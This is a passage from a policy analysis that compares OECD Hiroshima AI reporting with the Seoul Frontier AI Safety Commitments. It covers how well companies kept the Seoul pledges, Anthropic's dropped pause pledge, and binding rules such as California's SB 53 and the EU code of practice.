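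An "audited" label on a report would need to specify what the auditor had examined. Anthropic, for example, states that it has achieved ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An audit against that standard can show that a company has the required procedures, but not whether a particular model is safe to release. A general "audited" label could give readers the impression that the audit had covered both.

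The main objection to further demands is that they would drive away small firms. Bogen and colleagues themselves warned that asking for too much detail could discourage participation, especially by smaller companies. An audit takes both time and money. If customers came to expect the mark, a small firm with sound practices could look worse than a large one just because it could not pay for an audit.

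This is a good reason not to require audits of everyone, but a weak reason to ask no more of the largest developers. A company that can write a 60-page report can also state which parts an outsider has checked, and disclosing an existing audit takes very little work. Bogen and colleagues suggested a separate, lighter form for organisations that struggle with the full one, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations for the rest. The OECD chose a single questionnaire. It recommends who should answer each question without considering an organisation's size, so a model developer with five employees gets the same recommended questions as Google.

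## Whether reporting holds companies to account more than summit pledges do

The summit pledges most similar to the Code of Conduct are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Several companies take part in both schemes, so it is possible to compare what each scheme requires and what happened when one of the companies changed its policy.

### What companies promised in Seoul

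The UK and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 original signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

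Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The text contains eight commitments. A signatory will:

1. assess the risks of its most advanced models and systems throughout their life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and check whether a model has crossed them;
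3. explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds, including how it will secure unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot bring the risks back below it;
5. keep investing in its ability to do these things;
6. follow through on the first five commitments, and assign people and resources to the work;
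7. tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society;
8. explain what part outsiders play in assessing its models, its framework and whether it sticks to that framework.

The signatories also affirmed existing good practices, such as red-teaming, rewards for people who report flaws, and labels for AI-generated content. Most of these have a counterpart in the G7's 11 actions, but the thresholds and the promise to stop do not.

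The commitments are looser than they first appear because each company chooses its own thresholds and the signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future" as long as they explain the changes publicly.

Other summits produced less. Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. The Paris summit is relevant mainly because it was the deadline for the Seoul frameworks. The New Delhi pledges of 2026, which the OECD drew on for version 2.0, concern multilingual testing and data on AI use.

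### Specific promises or a common form

Direct comparisons of the two schemes are rare. The Future of Life Institute's index records participation in each scheme as a separate indicator but does not compare the two. The texts of the schemes can still be compared on the four conditions for accountability.

| | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima reporting |
|---|---|---|
| What companies disclose | A safety framework in any format, and how they carry it out | Answers to a common questionnaire, once a year |
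| Standard for judging them | Eight commitments, with thresholds that each company sets for itself | 11 actions, with no requirement to set a threshold |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular; companies explain what role outsiders play | OECD staff, for completeness but not substance |
| What follows a failure | Nothing specified | Possible removal from a web page |

The Seoul commitments set a stronger standard than the Hiroshima questionnaire. A company that has published no framework has plainly missed a Seoul commitment, and one that releases a model above its own threshold without adequate safeguards has broken one. It is hard to fail the Hiroshima questionnaire this way, because a company that accurately describes weak practices has done what the OECD asked. Version 2.0 asks about thresholds, which companies promised in Seoul to set, but the OECD also accepts answers from companies that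 have none.

The Hiroshima scheme makes information easier to find and compare than the Seoul pledges do. Seoul signatories publish frameworks on their own websites, under different names and with different structures, and the two governments created no register of them. Outside groups had to find the documents and decide what counted as a framework. The OECD publishes the Hiroshima reports in one place and dates each one, and all participants answer the same questions.

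However, the reporting has done little to cover the gaps that the Seoul pledges left. Only six of the 20 Seoul signatories appear on the OECD's register (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), and all six had already published safety frameworks. Of the other 14, the three Chinese signatories are ineligible, and the two from the United Arab Emirates may be too. The remaining nine, including Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Samsung, come from countries whose companies can file.

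### How well companies kept the Seoul promises

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge by the Paris deadline. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. These grades reflect one campaigning organisation's judgement of quality, so they are weaker evidence than a count of which documents exist.

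That count improved over the following months. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks in its tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight of the 20 as failing to honour the commitment.

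The Seoul deadline probably had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025. California and the EU were also moving towards requiring such documents that year, so the pledge does not explain the whole increase. Eight signatories ignored the pledge or met it only in part, and they faced no formal penalty.

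The published frameworks also vary in how much they commit a company to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared all 12 and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. A framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break the Seoul commitments, because companies may define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk. A framework with no halting conditions is harder to reconcile with the fourth commitment, and Cohere's is the only one that METR lists under neither kind of halt.

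Even the better frameworks are difficult to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the same 12 developers and concluded that many commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every best practice found in the group would score 54%, three times the median. Since each of those practices is already in use, unrealistic criteria do not fully explain the low scores.

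Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelled it "experimental", and published a short model card (a document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests) about three weeks later. In August, *TIME* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

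Both sides could cite the pledge. Signatories had promised to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, which supports the critics, but they had set no deadline for reporting after a release and had named no one to settle disagreements about it. Google's first Hiroshima report appeared on 18 April 2025, within days of the model card. An annual report on company practices was unlikely to settle when the documentation for one model was due, and the OECD does not rule on such complaints either.

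By mid-2026 the trackers were worried instead that companies were rewriting their published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some of them now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Google had already said in its February 2025 framework update that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

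The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ overall, and no other company scored above a C. They also criticised frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. The grades average the opinions of seven experts. The evidence that companies have retreated from pause pledges is firmer, because readers can compare successive versions of the frameworks.

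### A test case: Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had both signed the Seoul commitments and reported to the OECD before it changed its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped this pledge. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

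Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Its tests could not always establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. On biological weapons, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. This is a problem for the Seoul approach in general, because the signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, and one of the best-resourced among them sometimes could not tell.

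Under its new policy, Anthropic discloses more than before but promises less. The policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It sets public goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding", and the company will grade its own progress towards them. It also requires a detailed Risk Report every three to six months, with review by outside experts in certain circumstances, though none of Anthropic's models met the conditions for that review when the policy took effect.

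Someone who relied on Anthropic's 2025 Hiroshima report would not have known about the pledge to pause that the company later dropped. The report mentions the Responsible Scaling Policy several times but never mentions pausing. For details it refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub, where Anthropic (2025) promised "additional safeguards around security and deployment" at certain thresholds but again did not mention a pause. Readers had to go to the policy itself to find the commitment.

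The second report appeared on the register on 2 October 2026, more than seven months after the change. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire asks how a company sets its thresholds and decides on releases, so a full answer would describe the new policy. But those questions do not ask what has changed since the company's last report. Comparing the two reports would not reveal the change either, because the first did not mention the pledge. A reader would learn of the change from the reports only if Anthropic volunteered the information.

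Anthropic's website is a better record of the policy than a yearly questionnaire, which is too infrequent for a document that changes so often. The policy's page lists every version with its effective date, including three further revisions between April and May 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing the edits.

The case also exposes a weakness in the OECD's rules, which a company is less likely to break if its report makes fewer specific statements. An organisation can be delisted for acting in a way that does not match its report. Anthropic's 2025 report did not include its pledge to pause, so dropping the pledge could not contradict the report. OpenAI took a greater risk by stating its threshold rule in its 2025 report, because a reader could hold the report against it if it abandoned the rule.

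The Seoul commitments gave critics more grounds to object, but they did not settle whether Anthropic had broken them. The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold is close to the pledge that Anthropic dropped. But the signatories had allowed for changes of approach if they published their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. Giving up a unilateral pause could be seen as a change of approach or as abandoning the commitment, and neither government has the job of deciding which it is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

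### How much to expect from voluntary disclosure

Supporters of the Hiroshima reports value them mainly because they are standardised. Amanda Craig, who works on responsible AI policy at Microsoft, said in the OECD's September 2025 press release that the framework could streamline reporting and help organisations agree on what to disclose. Microsoft benefits from simpler reporting, but the Future of Life Institute, which does not, also views the framework positively. It describes the framework as the first globally standardised way for AI developers to disclose safety practices in comparable detail, and argues that publishing the reports puts developers' reputations at stake.

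The institute's own index shows how weak that pressure can be. It lists Anthropic's 2025 filing as a "substantive submission", the same label it gives Google's and OpenAI's, although most of Anthropic's answers only directed readers elsewhere. If an organisation whose job is to grade AI companies gives such different reports equal credit, a company has little reason to write the longer one.

Bogen and colleagues argue that the reports are useful but need better questions and some auditing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes much the same complaint about the documents that came out of the Seoul summit, so vagueness is not unique to the OECD's questionnaire. Companies write vaguely in both settings because specific statements can later be held against them, and a better questionnaire can only partly reduce this.

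Others want checks that companies do not control. The Midas Project called on governments and civil society to deny companies the reputational benefits of promises they fail to keep, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers repeatedly asked for independent audits. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made a related point, suggesting that no AI company can slow down alone without action from regulators. This argument is plausible, though convenient for a company that has just dropped a pledge. A company that pauses while its competitors continue loses customers and staff, and may not make the world any safer.

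This argument is strongest for promises that are expensive to keep. Public reporting can be enough to learn whether a company has a whistleblowing channel or labels its images, since outsiders can often check such things and companies lose little by doing them. But a company would have to keep a promise to hold back a valuable model when breaking it is most profitable, and filling in a questionnaire doesn't change that incentive.

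Voluntary schemes can still influence later laws. Anthropic says its policy and similar ones informed laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice, and GovAI agrees that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three. These frameworks, the kind of document that the Seoul signatories promised to publish, gave legislators a model to copy.

### Duties with sanctions or auditors behind them

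California's SB 53 turns part of the Seoul pledge into law. A large developer must, as METR quotes the act, "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that covers how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and the European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral AI has signed the code, though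 it never published the framework it promised in Seoul. Meta declined to sign.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, like the Hiroshima reports, but involves outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire them by 31 December. Three of the six have never reported to the OECD. The audits could provide the verification that both older schemes lack, but their value will depend on what the auditors may examine and how much of their findings the public sees.

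These duties narrow the use of the Hiroshima reports but do not make them redundant. In *Bridging frameworks* (2026), an OECD blog post that gives their own views, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter argue that the reports complement EU rules. They cite a mapping by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 of the questionnaire touch on requirements that EU rules also cover. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU rules, which is a little under half of the whole questionnaire. A company that has gathered evidence for EU regulators can therefore reuse much of it for the OECD.

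This makes reporting easier, which may lead more companies to report but won't necessarily make the reports more informative. The larger benefit would come from publication, because companies send some of their EU compliance documents to regulators rather than publishing them. A Hiroshima report could show customers and researchers part of that evidence, and they would have more reason to trust it if a regulator had seen the same material. But companies would have to copy the substance of those documents into their reports, and the OECD lets them decide how much to include. Large developers in California must publish their frameworks anyway, so a report that only summarises the framework adds little. A report from a deployer in a country with no AI law may be the only public account of how that organisation manages AI.
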